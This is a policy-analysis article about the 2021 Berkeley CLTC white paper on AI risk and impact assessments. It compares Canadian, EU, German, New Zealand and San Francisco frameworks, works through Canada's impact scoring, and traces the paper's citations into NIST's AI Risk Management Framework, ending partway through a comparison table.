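# Guidance for the Development of AI Risk and Impact Assessments: the 2021 Berkeley white paper

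## AI impact assessments before August 2021

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, published the white paper *Guidance for the Development of AI Risk and Impact Assessments* in August 2021. In it, Louis Au Yeung compared AI assessment frameworks from Canada, the European Union, New Zealand, Germany and San Francisco. The recommendations were mainly for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes standards and guidance but does not regulate. NIST was then starting work on an AI risk management framework.

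An AI impact assessment is a structured review of how an AI system may affect people, society or the environment. The organization that wants to use the system usually carries out the review itself, before launch, and records its findings. An AI risk assessment is narrower in principle, since it covers only the harm a system may cause and how severe and likely that harm is. In practice officials use the two terms interchangeably. Canada's government has a questionnaire named the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and its official guide, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, calls it a "mandatory risk assessment tool". "Algorithmic impact assessment", or AIA, is also the general name for an impact assessment of an automated decision system, meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. An audit generally comes later, when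 an auditor, often from outside the organization, checks an existing system against a stated standard or tests what it has done.

### Early proposals

Impact assessments are much older than concern about algorithms. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, and the public can comment. The EU's data protection law requires organizations to assess high-risk uses of personal data before they begin. Companies that assess their impact on human rights are supposed to consult the people whose rights are at stake. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* likened Canada's questionnaire to the tools of all three fields. AI assessments have adopted the early timing and written record of these older assessments, but they have included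 public participation much less consistently.

Demand for algorithmic impact assessments grew out of reporting on software in courts and public agencies. ProPublica journalists found racial bias in software that predicts whether a person will commit crimes, according to Government Technology's *Anti-Bias Toolkit Offers Government a Closer Look at Automated Decision-Making*. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and colleagues. The paper proposed that public agencies disclose the automated decision systems they had or planned to buy, assess the systems' effects on fairness and bias, let outside researchers examine them and invite public comment. People affected by a system would also be able to challenge an inadequate assessment.

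Canada's federal government was working on its own tool in the same year. *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper on the project, defined an impact assessment as a tool for analyzing the possible consequences of an initiative. It gave public distrust as one reason for the project, citing an Ipsos poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable for algorithms to decide who gets government support such as employment insurance.

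The main legislative attempt in the United States was the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which would have extended assessments to private companies. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Senate version with Cory Booker on April 10 and called it a "critical first step" against biased algorithmic decisions (Wyden, 2019). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would have written the rules. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *Automated decision systems of covered entities* (2019), the bill covered companies that made more than $50 million a year, held personal information on at least a million consumers or devices, or acted mainly as data brokers. Its definition of an automated decision system included even statistical software that only "facilitates human decision making".

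The bill required assessments only for high-risk systems. According to LegiScan's summary, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), an assessment had to describe the system in detail, weigh its costs and benefits, determine the risks to the privacy and security of personal information, and explain what the company had done to reduce those risks. The House version gathered 31 cosponsors, all Democrats, but stalled at once. ProPublica's page tracking the bill, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), dates the last major action to the day after its introduction.

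By 2021 some researchers were questioning what such assessments measure. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) distinguished the harms people suffer from the "impacts" an assessment records. It treated an impact as a construct, because somebody has to decide which effects to count and how to measure them, and the measure may reflect the harm poorly. If the developer or the agency decides alone, a system can pass its assessment while people suffer harms that nobody listed. The paper proposed giving affected communities a part in defining the impacts. Its argument applies with some force to any framework in which an organization scores itself, which includes much of what governments had built by then.

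In a law of January 1, 2021, Congress meanwhile gave NIST two years to work on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The order is now part of Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code. The framework must provide standards, best practices and procedures for developing trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks. It must also set common definitions for properties such as explainability, safety, fairness and bias, provide case studies, and align with international standards "as appropriate". It may not require anyone to use particular technology products. The order does not mention impact assessments or risk tiers, so whether the framework would include either was an open question when Au Yeung wrote the white paper.

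### The five frameworks in 2021

Public accounts of the white paper name only two of the instruments it compared, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the EU's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act. Judging by subject and date, the likely candidates for the other jurisdictions are New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, the 2019 opinion of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, and the Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit that San Francisco helped to write.

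Of these five, only Canada's directive was both binding and already in operation with a fixed scale of safeguards. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issues directives that are mandatory for federal organizations but do not apply to private companies. The 2021 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applied to systems that recommend or make administrative decisions about clients of external government services, if a department had developed or bought them after April 1, 2020. It excluded national security systems, systems still in testing, and officers of Parliament such as the Auditor General. A department had to complete the questionnaire before putting a system into production, publish the final results, and update them when the system's function or scope changed. Non-compliance could lead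 to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows.

The questionnaire assigns each system to one of four levels. Some duties hold at every level, among them testing data for bias, consulting the department's lawyers and telling clients how they can challenge a decision. Others grow with the level:

| Level | Expected impact | Expert review | Public notice | Final decision | Approval to operate |
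|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible, short-term | At least one form of review | Plain-language notice | System may decide alone | None |
| III | High; hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one form of review | Notice plus published documentation | Human | Deputy head of the department |
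| IV | Very high; irreversible, perpetual | At least two reviewers, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Notice plus published documentation | Human | Treasury Board |

Unlike Level II, Level III requires a human to make the final decision and the department's most senior official to approve the system.

### Scoring a benefits system in Canada

Each answer about risk adds points to a raw impact score, and each answer about safeguards adds points to a mitigation score. In the edition of the official guide that was current in May 2024, the maximum was 126 points for raw impact and 46 for mitigation. (The maxima change as officials revise the questions, and these figures are later than the white paper. By May 2026 they were 169 and 77, with the same formula, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.) The rule for combining the two scores is short:

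- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% of its maximum or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

The level then depends on the current score as a percentage of the maximum raw score. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

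Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how the points add up for a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. Staff must recalculate claims when new information arrives, and about 300,000 of these tasks accumulate each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise a person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the program can close the cases with no change and staff can work on the rest. It sorts existing claims and does not decide who is eligible.

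The department's answers produced 30 raw points: 2 for the project, 1 for the type of decision, 9 for impact and 18 for data. Most of the score came from matters such as using personal information and drawing on several data sources. The safeguards earned 29 points. Using the 2024 maximum scores, that is 63% of the 46 points available for safeguards, too little for the deduction. The 30 raw points are 24% of the 126 available, which is consistent with the Level I on the form. At that level, the department needed no expert review or public notice.

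Three more points would have moved the model to Level II, and some of the answers were matters of judgment. The department answered that clients in this line of business were not particularly vulnerable, which scored 0 points. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which scored 1 point, although the worst case described on the same form is a person who is owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. The department put the model's accuracy in identifying no-change claims at 90%. It lost one mitigation point because nobody outside the federal government took part in the consultations. This is close to the situation Metcalf and colleagues had described, in which the system's operator decides what counts as an impact and how large it is.

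A system that recommends whether to grant or refuse a benefit would score higher. Suppose it scores 14 points for the project, 3 for the algorithm, 3 for the decision, 26 for impact and 22 for data. Its total is 68 of 126, or 54%, which is Level III. If the department's safeguards earn 36 of the 46 mitigation points (78%), the score stays at 68. With 37 points (80.4%), the department deducts 15% and the score falls to 57.8, or 46% of the maximum, which is Level II. At that level, the 2021 directive would no longer require a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system.

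The deduction is all or nothing, and it changes a system's level only when the raw score is near a boundary. A system with a raw score between 51% and about 59% can fall from Level III to Level II, while one at 65% stays in Level III however good its safeguards are. Carrying out the safeguards that the directive prescribes for a level does not itself lower the level. To lower it, the department has to complete a new assessment with updated information. Under the guide, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but it means that a department that does not know how bad an effect might be records the mildest answer and receives the lowest risk score for that question.

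### Lists, pyramids and voluntary matrices

On April 21, 2021, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which divided uses of AI into four levels of risk, mostly by naming the uses in the law. It would ban a short list of practices, including social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems included safety components of regulated products and systems in listed fields such as hiring, credit, policing and migration. Chatbots and deepfakes would be subject to disclosure rules, and all other uses would face no new obligations, only voluntary codes of conduct.

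Most of the law would apply only to systems classified as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company or agency that develops a system or has it developed, would have to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment before sale. Providers could do this assessment themselves for most of the listed uses. Users of high-risk systems would have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system's operation. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover.

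The proposal's high-risk list included systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim benefits. The illustrative Canadian system would therefore have been high-risk in Europe whatever its safeguards, and the real Employment Insurance model might well have been too. A list is harder to manipulate than a score, but it misses dangerous uses that its drafters did not foresee. The proposal was not yet binding in August 2021. The European Audiovisual Observatory explained at the time that Parliament and the member states still had to consider it, and that it would apply directly across the EU only after adoption.

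Germany's proposal also had no legal force, but it graded risk more finely than the other four. According to the BfDI, the federal data protection commissioner, the federal government set up the Datenethikkommission, or Data Ethics Commission, in July 2018 with members from science, politics and industry as well as privacy and consumer advocates. The commission's 2019 opinion recommended that a new EU regulation sort algorithmic systems by "criticality", the combined likelihood and severity of harm. Severity covered the rights at stake, the number of people affected, and damage to society beyond the sum of individual harms. Likelihood depended partly on the algorithm's role in the decision and on whether the effects were reversible.

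The panel drew five levels as a pyramid. Level 1 systems, with little or no potential for harm, needed no special measures. From Level 2, the operator should have to produce and publish a risk assessment, and regulators might inspect the system afterward. Level 3 could justify licensing before use. At Level 4 the panel wanted much fuller disclosure, up to the factors in a calculation and their weights, and possibly a live interface for regulators to monitor the system. Level 5 meant a full or partial ban. The panel wanted the published assessment to cover risks to self-determination, privacy, bodily integrity, property and equal treatment, along with measures of quality and fairness such as error rates for particular groups. This proposal was much more specific about evidence than Canada's questionnaire, which gives a department points for having a documented process to test for bias but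 doesn't require it to enter the results.

The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) was a working but voluntary instrument that bound only the agencies that signed it. There were 21 signatories at the launch, according to GovTech Review's *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter*. The charter gives no technical definition of "algorithm", on the ground that a very simple one can do as much harm as a complex one. Signatories place each use in a matrix by the likelihood of an unintended adverse outcome (improbable, occasional or probable) and its impact (low, moderate or high). The agency "could" apply the charter if the resulting rating is low, "should" if it is moderate, and "must" if it is high.

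A higher rating therefore makes one fixed set of commitments compulsory, rather than adding safeguards as in Canada. These commitments include plain-English documentation, consultation with the people affected, regular peer review, a channel for appeals, and a Māori perspective consistent with the Treaty of Waitangi. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *The Algorithm Charter* describes an algorithm the ministry uses to list cases suitable for attachment orders, a way of collecting debts. The ministry rated it low risk, with low impact and occasional likelihood, because an officer reviews each case.

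Officials knew that self-rating would draw criticism. Before the launch, staff at the statistics agency set out the objections in a briefing to the minister.

 

Stats NZ's *Releasing the Algorithm Charter* (2020), the text of that briefing, predicted that some civil society groups would criticize the charter for letting agencies rate the risk of their own algorithms. A few agencies had complained that the terms in the matrix were too vague to apply. Stats NZ replied that agencies had the public's interests in mind and knew their own work best, and it promised worked examples and a review after one year. This reply depends on trusting the agencies, and the charter had no outside check on ratings that were too low.

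San Francisco's 2018 toolkit was the least formal of the five. The city's data office wrote it with the Center for Government Excellence (GovEx) at Johns Hopkins University, Harvard's Civic Analytics Network and the volunteer group Data Community DC. Any local government could use it for free, but none was required to, including San Francisco. One part helps staff rate an algorithm's risks, and the other matches those risks with ways to reduce them.

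Route Fifty's *Making Algorithms Less Biased* (2018) describes a toolkit with seven categories of risk. One is accountability, which covers who or what makes the decision, whether anyone can explain it and whether a review process exists. Another concern is historical bias, and a project could be at high risk if its dataset predates several changes in an organization's culture. The toolkit rates software that decides automatically as riskier than software that only presents information, and closed code as riskier than code an auditor can inspect. Depending on the case, the remedy might be a program to monitor performance or a large review board, and Andrew Nicklin of GovEx said that for some projects the right response was to consider "not doing it". New York City tried the toolkit on the automation behind its teacher evaluations, and other local governments tried it on algorithms that estimate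 whether a child is at risk of abuse or neglect.

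## What the white paper compared and recommended

Louis Au Yeung had recently earned a Master of Public Policy from Berkeley's Goldman School when CLTC published the white paper in August 2021. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, covered the release that month and listed six recommendations. The account below relies on that article and on passages Berkeley researchers quoted in a September 2021 submission to NIST.

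Au Yeung compared how the five frameworks handle the same questions, such as which effects on human rights and the environment to consider and how to manage different degrees of risk. Au Yeung's premise was that an assessment lets an organization tell risky systems from harmless ones and choose safeguards "proportionate to the risks". Au Yeung also expected widespread assessments to raise public confidence in AI. However, a published assessment may reassure people about a system without making it safer.

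The recommendations were for NIST and for governments at every level. NIST could write some of them into its guidance, but others, including a ban on certain systems, needed a legislature or a purchasing agency to act.

### Safeguards in the five frameworks

The first recommendation was to treat six mitigation measures as an essential starting point: human oversight, external review and engagement, documentation, testing for and reducing bias, telling affected people that a system is in use, and regular monitoring and evaluation. According to MeriTalk, all the surveyed frameworks emphasize these measures. If that is right, NIST had a ready-made minimum that governments with quite different legal systems already accepted.

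The table below is an independent check of the claim and does not come from the white paper. The Canadian column is based on the 2021 directive of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the European column on the European Commission's proposal, the German column on the Data Ethics Commission's summary of its opinion, and the New Zealand column on the New Zealand Government's charter. The San Francisco column has a weaker basis because it relies on descriptions of the toolkit in Route Fifty, Government Technology and Meeting of the Minds' *Our Algorithms are Biased*, not on the toolkit itself. Au Yeung may have used other documents for Germany, New Zealand or San Francisco, which would change some of the entries.

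| Measure | Canada | EU proposal | Germany | New Zealand | San Francisco (from descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Human makes final decision at Levels III and IV | High-risk systems | Override for automated law enforcement; no general rule | Contact point and appeal channel | Human review advised |
| External review | From Level II, though reviewers may be federal experts | Some high-risk systems; providers assess most listed uses themselves | Audits possible from Level 2, licensing from Level 3 | Peer review, not necessarily external | Review board in some cases |
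| Documentation | All levels | High-risk systems | Published risk assessment from Level 2 | Optional | Not described |
| Bias testing | Data tests at all levels | High-risk systems, under data quality rules | From Level 2, within the risk assessment | "Identifying and managing bias" | Rates the risk of bias |
| Notice to people affected | From Level II | Chatbots, deepfakes and some biometric systems | Labels from Level 2 | General explanation; no individual notice | Not described |
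| Monitoring | All levels | High-risk systems | Monitoring procedures possible from Level 2 | Regular peer review | Monitoring program in some cases |

The claim is only loosely true. Every framework deals with bias in some way and has some form of oversight, review and monitoring. Notice has the least support. New Zealand's charter commits agencies to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, but it does not require them to tell a person that an algorithm helped decide their case. The European proposal had no general duty to inform people subject to a high-risk system. Support for documentation is also weaker than it looks, because the New Zealand charter mentions plain-English documentation only as something transparency "may include".

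The entries for human oversight describe quite different arrangements. In New Zealand, an agency could name a contact person, offer an appeal and explain what its staff do, and still let software make every initial decision. The German commission wanted people to be able to override automated enforcement of the law, but also wanted the state to fully automate more administrative procedures, particularly for services and benefits. It proposed replacing the EU data protection law's general ban on purely automated decisions with more flexible, risk-based rules.

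Even requiring a human to make the decision may achieve little. The Data Ethics Commission sorted decisions by how much room the software leaves for human judgment. In an "algorithm-based" decision, a person uses information the software calculates but remains free to judge. In an "algorithm-driven" decision, a person still formally decides, but the system's output limits their options in practice. An "algorithm-determined" decision takes effect automatically. The commission thought the first two could influence people's lives almost as much as the third and wanted extra protection for them. An official with a few minutes per case and no independent information may satisfy Canada's Level III rule while approving whatever the system recommends.

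Agencies may also lack the skills for these measures. The New Zealand Government's later review of its charter found that not all agencies had the expertise to measure bias or ensure appropriate human oversight. Agencies asked for a community of practice to share examples and problems. Requiring bias tests without supplying that expertise is likely to produce poor tests, though this is more a reason to fund training than to drop the requirement.

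A list of essential measures is also in tension with Au Yeung's own principle of proportionate safeguards. Most of the measures in the table apply only above a certain level of risk, and only Canada requires several of them for every system within its directive's scope. Requiring all six for every use of AI would therefore go further than any of the five frameworks. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, had already objected to excessive scope in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), a response to the German opinion. It warned of overregulation and useless bureaucracy if a regulatory scheme attributed potential harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. The complaint is a little unfair to the commission, which wanted no special measures at Level 1, but it would apply to a universal minimum. The recommendation is easier to defend if "starting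 point" means the measures an organization should consider first, with the risk tier determining which of them it must carry out.

Comparing texts cannot show whether any of this reduces harm. Five governments may choose the same safeguard because it works, or because their officials read the same reports. To find out, researchers would need records of harm, such as wrongful refusals of benefits, from before and after an agency began its assessments, or from similar agencies with and without them. Canada's directive required departments to publish information on how effectively a system met its program's objectives. But a system can meet those objectives and still harm some of the people it affects, and the information would not show what the assessment had changed. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warned that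 identifying and assessing risks "alone does not ensure risks are avoided". It called for independent audits and oversight bodies alongside assessments.

### Wider effects and the people affected

Second, Au Yeung recommended counting effects on inclusiveness and sustainability, to protect the wider interests of society and keep marginalized communities from falling behind. An assessment that considers only the person receiving a decision will miss these effects. A hiring tool might rank its applicants consistently while its interface prevents people with certain disabilities from applying. Likewise, the electricity a large model uses is unrelated to how fairly it treats any individual.

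Some of the frameworks already addressed sustainability. Canada's directive defined its impact levels by effects on rights, health, economic interests and the "ongoing sustainability of an ecosystem". The German commission understood sustainability more broadly, to include human skills and participation as well as the environment. Although the European proposal included large fines, it only encouraged providers to make voluntary commitments on environmental sustainability, accessibility for disabled people and the diversity of development teams.

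It is hard to decide who is responsible for a diffuse effect. A department that builds a small application on another company's model cannot easily say how much of the energy used in training to attribute to its own project. It is also hard to compare unlike harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the ranking of risks as subjective, because it depends on whose risks count and how those people might experience them. No formula settles how much extra energy use would outweigh a small fall in wrongful refusals of benefits. Whoever assigns the points in a scored questionnaire has to decide such questions, and the person filling it in may not notice the choice. These problems suggest reporting wider effects separately instead of folding them into a single score, but they do not justify leaving those effects out, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

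Au Yeung's third recommendation was that the individuals and communities affected by AI systems should help design the assessments and "co-construct" their criteria. This goes further than consulting people about one project, because by then the assessment's questions are already fixed. Metcalf and colleagues similarly argued that affected communities should help define what an impact is. The German opinion offered one possible model, though for a code of conduct rather than an assessment form. An independent commission would write an "Algorithmic Accountability Code" with the involvement of civil society, and the law could require operators to declare that they would comply with it.

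New Zealand's experience shows why the stage at which communities are involved matters, since a community can have a clear explanation of an algorithm and still have no say in the standard the agency uses to judge it. The Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga (TMR 2020) objected to the draft charter partly because its obligations to Māori were unclear. The network also argued that transparency about what an agency had done could not settle whether communities found it ethical or acceptable, and criticized the draft for relying on agencies' own accountability processes without requiring independent review.

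Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) starts from the premise that organizations without large technical teams can assess a system through focused conversations with the people it is most likely to affect, preferably while the project is still an idea. According to Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, the toolkit came out of 18 months of piloting. For a single project, where an organization can identify the people concerned, this is a good answer to the practical objection that participation takes time and money, which small organizations have little of. It is less helpful for a general framework like NIST's, which might apply to medical software, credit scoring and factory robots. Nobody represents everyone affected by all those systems, and organized groups with paid staff are the most likely to take part.

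### Bans and repeated assessments

The fourth recommendation was to ban specific AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, so that governments do not compromise fundamental values and safety. Without such a limit, an assessment can become a way to approve any system, provided the applicant lists enough safeguards. The precedents were the German commission's Level 5 and the European list of prohibited practices.

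The European list also shows how hard it is to write a ban. Besides social scoring, the European Commission proposed to prohibit systems that distort a person's behavior through subliminal techniques or by exploiting a vulnerability such as age or disability. These prohibitions applied only if the system caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm, so financial loss alone did not count. The ban on social scoring covered public authorities and those acting for them, but not companies scoring people for their own purposes. Police could not use live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places, except to search for particular victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in sufficiently serious crimes. These exceptions would let police build and maintain a system that the law supposedly forbids,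 but without them police could not use it to search for a missing child.

NIST had a simpler problem, which was that it cannot ban anything. It could at most advise organizations not to proceed when risks were too great. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats this option as part of ordinary planning for risk reduction. The advice is useful to an undecided organization but has little effect on one that wants to go ahead.

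Au Yeung's fifth recommendation was to periodically reassess systems that continue to learn after launch, to check whether they still met the required standards after notable changes. An assessment describes a model at one moment, and new data can later change its behavior without anyone deciding to redesign it.

It is hard to say which changes are notable enough to require a new assessment. In 2021, Canada required one when a system's functionality or scope changed. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies a similar test to systems developed or procured after April 1, 2020, under which "significant modifications" lead to a new assessment and possibly to updated privacy, security and legal reviews. The European proposal defined a "substantial modification" as one that affected a system's compliance with the high-risk requirements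 or changed its intended purpose.

Suppose a model that ranks benefit claims retrains itself every month. Its function and scope stay the same and each change is small, but after two years it may treat some groups of claimants quite differently. Under Canada's 2021 wording, no single month's change would clearly trigger a new assessment. The European definition handles this better in principle because it depends on the effect on compliance, but somebody has to notice that effect first. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges this problem and notes that organizations often combine a test for significant change with a fixed date for reassessment. Canada's directive scheduled a review of its own text every six months but set no interval for repeating a system's assessment. Its requirement to monitor outcomes on a schedule could partly make up for this if the department measured results for each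 group separately.

A fixed reassessment date also helps with risks that arise when the system has not changed. For example, a model may become more harmful because a recession brings in claimants unlike those in its training data. Frequent reassessments cost money, and staff may begin to copy old answers, so it would make sense to set the interval by risk tier.

### Procurement and the limits of self-interest

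The sixth recommendation was to tie assessments to procurement and purchasing decisions, to give organizations a reason to use a voluntary framework. A government that buys only assessed systems can influence its suppliers without a new law, and a supplier that has completed an assessment for one public customer can offer the results to others.

When a department buys software, the vendor may treat the code as a trade secret, which makes an independent check impossible. Canada's directive already dealt with this problem by requiring departments to obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary software they used. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also required that the government retain the right to test the system when an audit, investigation or court case made this necessary, and to authorize outside parties to examine it. The government can obtain such rights much more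 easily before it signs a contract than after something has gone wrong.

Procurement depends on the skill of the people who do it, and the AI Now Institute (2023) argues that procurement officers and agency staff often lack the technical expertise to evaluate algorithmic systems. Vendors can therefore exaggerate what a product does, or offer a discount that an agency short of money finds hard to refuse. If the vendor also supplies the assessment, it may only promote the product. Canada's requirement for expert review at Level II and above is a partial remedy, since the reviewer does not have to be an employee of the purchasing department. Procurement also has no direct effect on systems that companies build for themselves or sell only to private customers.

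Au Yeung's broader reason for not relying on goodwill came from a comparison with NIST's Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide to managing privacy risks that appeals partly to an organization's own interests. When a company mishandles personal data, its customers usually suffer first, so managers may treat the problem as somebody else's. The framework links that harm back to the company, which Au Yeung wrote may suffer through "its reputation taking a hit or revenue loss from customers moving elsewhere". Managers can then weigh privacy alongside the other risks they handle. Au Yeung called this "parity" and thought it led to better-informed decisions.

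But Au Yeung argued that NIST should include "more stringent elements" for AI than it had in the Privacy Framework, because AI systems "might cause physical harm or violate fundamental values". Physical harm is the stronger reason, since privacy is itself a fundamental value in many legal systems and the Privacy Framework already dealt with threats to it. Injury and death differ from privacy violations, at least in degree, because a company cannot reverse them and its own losses may be tiny compared with the victim's.

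The argument about lost revenue assumes that people can take their business elsewhere, which is another reason to doubt self-interest, especially for the public systems in Au Yeung's comparison. Someone who claims unemployment benefits cannot choose a different government, and a job applicant rejected by a screening program was never the software company's customer. Bad publicity may still worry the agency or the employer, but only if the harm becomes known, and people often cannot tell that an algorithm contributed to a decision. Notifying the people affected, the measure with the weakest support in the table, would therefore make even the voluntary approach work better.

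In Bipartisan Policy Center's *Six Takeaways from Experts on AI Impact Assessments*, however, a panel favored NIST's process of testing a voluntary framework with stakeholders before considering binding rules. The article contrasts this with the EU's approach, which could require companies to give regulators their source code. The panel's position has some merit because nobody has shown which safeguards work, but it also delays protection for people already affected by these systems. Congress had in any case ordered a voluntary framework, so any stricter elements that NIST added would have remained optional until a purchasing agency or a legislature required them.

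## Citations and the NIST framework, 2021 to 2023

The best-documented use of the white paper is in a letter to NIST. In July 2021 NIST asked the public what its AI risk management framework should contain, and six UC Berkeley researchers replied on September 15, about five weeks after CLTC released the paper. Their letter, *Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), cites the white paper under six of the numbered topics in NIST's request. Three of the signatories, Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and Ifejesu Ogunleye, worked in CLTC's AI Security Initiative, and the other three at neighboring Berkeley centers. The letter therefore shows that researchers at Berkeley found the paper useful, but not that it had influence elsewhere.

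### Six citations in one letter

The letter cites the paper as "Yeung 2021", omitting "Au" from the surname Au Yeung. A search for "Au Yeung" will miss all of these citations.

| Topic in NIST's request | What the citation supports |
|---|---|
| 1. Challenges | A voluntary framework may be too weak for risks to society, so NIST should go further than in its Privacy Framework |
| 3. Principles | Other assessment frameworks already consider sustainability and inclusivity |
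| 5. Existing tools | Au Yeung has compared the approaches of the EU, Canada, New Zealand, Germany and San Francisco |
| 7. Alignment with other efforts | The same comparison |
| 10. Structure | NIST could link the framework to purchasing, and appeals to an organization's self-interest may not be enough |
| 12. Governance | Other frameworks also consider avoiding systems that pose unacceptable risks |

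Barrett and colleagues draw on Au Yeung's own argument only under topics 1 and 10, where they quote the same sentence about physical harm and fundamental values. Under topic 1 they also suggest that "more stringent elements" might mean technical standards to accompany the guidance, structured audits, and certification before anyone deploys a system in a high-risk setting. Under the other four topics they cite the paper as a source on what existing frameworks contain. For sustainability and inclusivity, for example, they quote an OECD principle and add that other frameworks include the same considerations.

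The citation under governance also softens the recommendation. Au Yeung had called for bans on certain systems, while the letter asks NIST, which cannot prohibit anything, to "encourage organizations to consider entirely avoiding" them.

The letter makes requests similar to Au Yeung's other three recommendations without citing the white paper. It recommends that outside stakeholders help identify risks, and cites a project management handbook and guidance from Microsoft. It also recommends independent audits and the monitoring of systems that continue to learn. For accountability in impact assessments, the topic closest to Au Yeung's, it recommends a 2021 Data & Society report that lists ten components of an accountable assessment. The letter came from researchers who worked alongside Au Yeung's institution, but the white paper was only one of its dozens of references.

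The letter was mainly concerned with societal-scale risks. A notice from CITRIS, one of the Berkeley centers involved, titled *NIST’s AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks*, describes recommendations to reduce risks to democracy and security, risks to human rights and well-being, and the risk of global catastrophes. The letter also identifies a limitation of assessing a system by its intended use. A general-purpose model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of 2020, has many uses its developer never planned. If ten government departments build applications on one model, each can fill in Canada's questionnaire for its own application without anyone assessing a flaw that all ten share.

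The researchers proposed an "assessment of generality", a check of how many different tasks a system can do. They hoped it would be quick and cheap for the many narrow systems and would identify the few general ones, which would then need deeper and more frequent assessment over a longer time horizon. It would help with the shared flaw by giving the model's developer something to assess before any department chooses a use. It would not replace the departments' own assessments, because the harm from a wrong answer depends heavily on whether it goes into a draft email or a benefits decision.

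### Later papers and press notice

The Berkeley researchers continued to advise NIST as it produced a concept paper and two drafts, but they stopped citing the white paper. *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, April 2022) repeats the 2021 request about entirely avoiding systems with unacceptable risks in nearly the same words, but this time without a citation. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (September 2022) does not cite the paper either. Neither spelling of the surname appears in these two letters.

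The white paper's absence from a longer study by some of the same researchers is more telling. In June 2022, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offered NIST draft text for the framework, mainly on misuse, human rights and catastrophic risks. The study drew on earlier submissions to NIST, including the group's own, and three of its four authors regularly signed the group's letters. Its reference list includes another CLTC paper, on how organizations put AI principles into practice, but not Au Yeung's. The study moves the "comprehensive set of governance mechanisms", the proposal where one of the 2021 citations had appeared, to a list of ideas for later versions of the framework.

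In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 16 assessment frameworks, including Canada's questionnaire, the San Francisco toolkit and NIST's second draft, but did not cite the white paper. The omission reveals little about the white paper's quality, because they selected frameworks in practical use and excluded academic papers from the sample. However, their review of related work discusses a January 2022 survey of assessment methods by the accounting firm EY and the consultancy Trilateral Research, so a comparison like Au Yeung's would have fitted there.

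Press coverage was similarly thin, amounting to one article. MeriTalk published it in August 2021, drawing partly on a CLTC press release. MeriTalk SLG, the outlet's site for state and local government, ran the same text, which put it before the city and state officials who might have used the recommendations.

### The framework NIST published

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework groups activities into four functions. Map covers identifying a system's context and possible risks, Measure covers evaluating those risks, and Manage covers deciding which to avoid, reduce or accept. Govern covers the policies and responsibilities behind the other three. Each function lists outcomes for the organization to achieve, and a companion Playbook suggests how.

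Congress had left open whether the framework would include impact assessments or risk tiers. The framework includes impact assessment as an activity, mostly under its Map function, in which an organization identifies effects on individuals, communities and society and estimates their likelihood and magnitude. NIST did not provide a questionnaire or scoring formula, and the framework has no tiers that assign safeguards to a system. Xia and colleagues accordingly classed the framework's second draft as "descriptive", and Canada's questionnaire and the San Francisco toolkit as "procedural".

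The table compares version 1.0 with Au Yeung's six recommendations.

| Recommendation | AI RMF 1.0 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Six basic mitigation measures | Includes oversight, documentation, bias evaluation and monitoring; allows internal review; no outcome for telling people that a system is in use | Partial |
| Inclusiveness and sustainability | Includes environmental impact, accessibility and diversity | Close |
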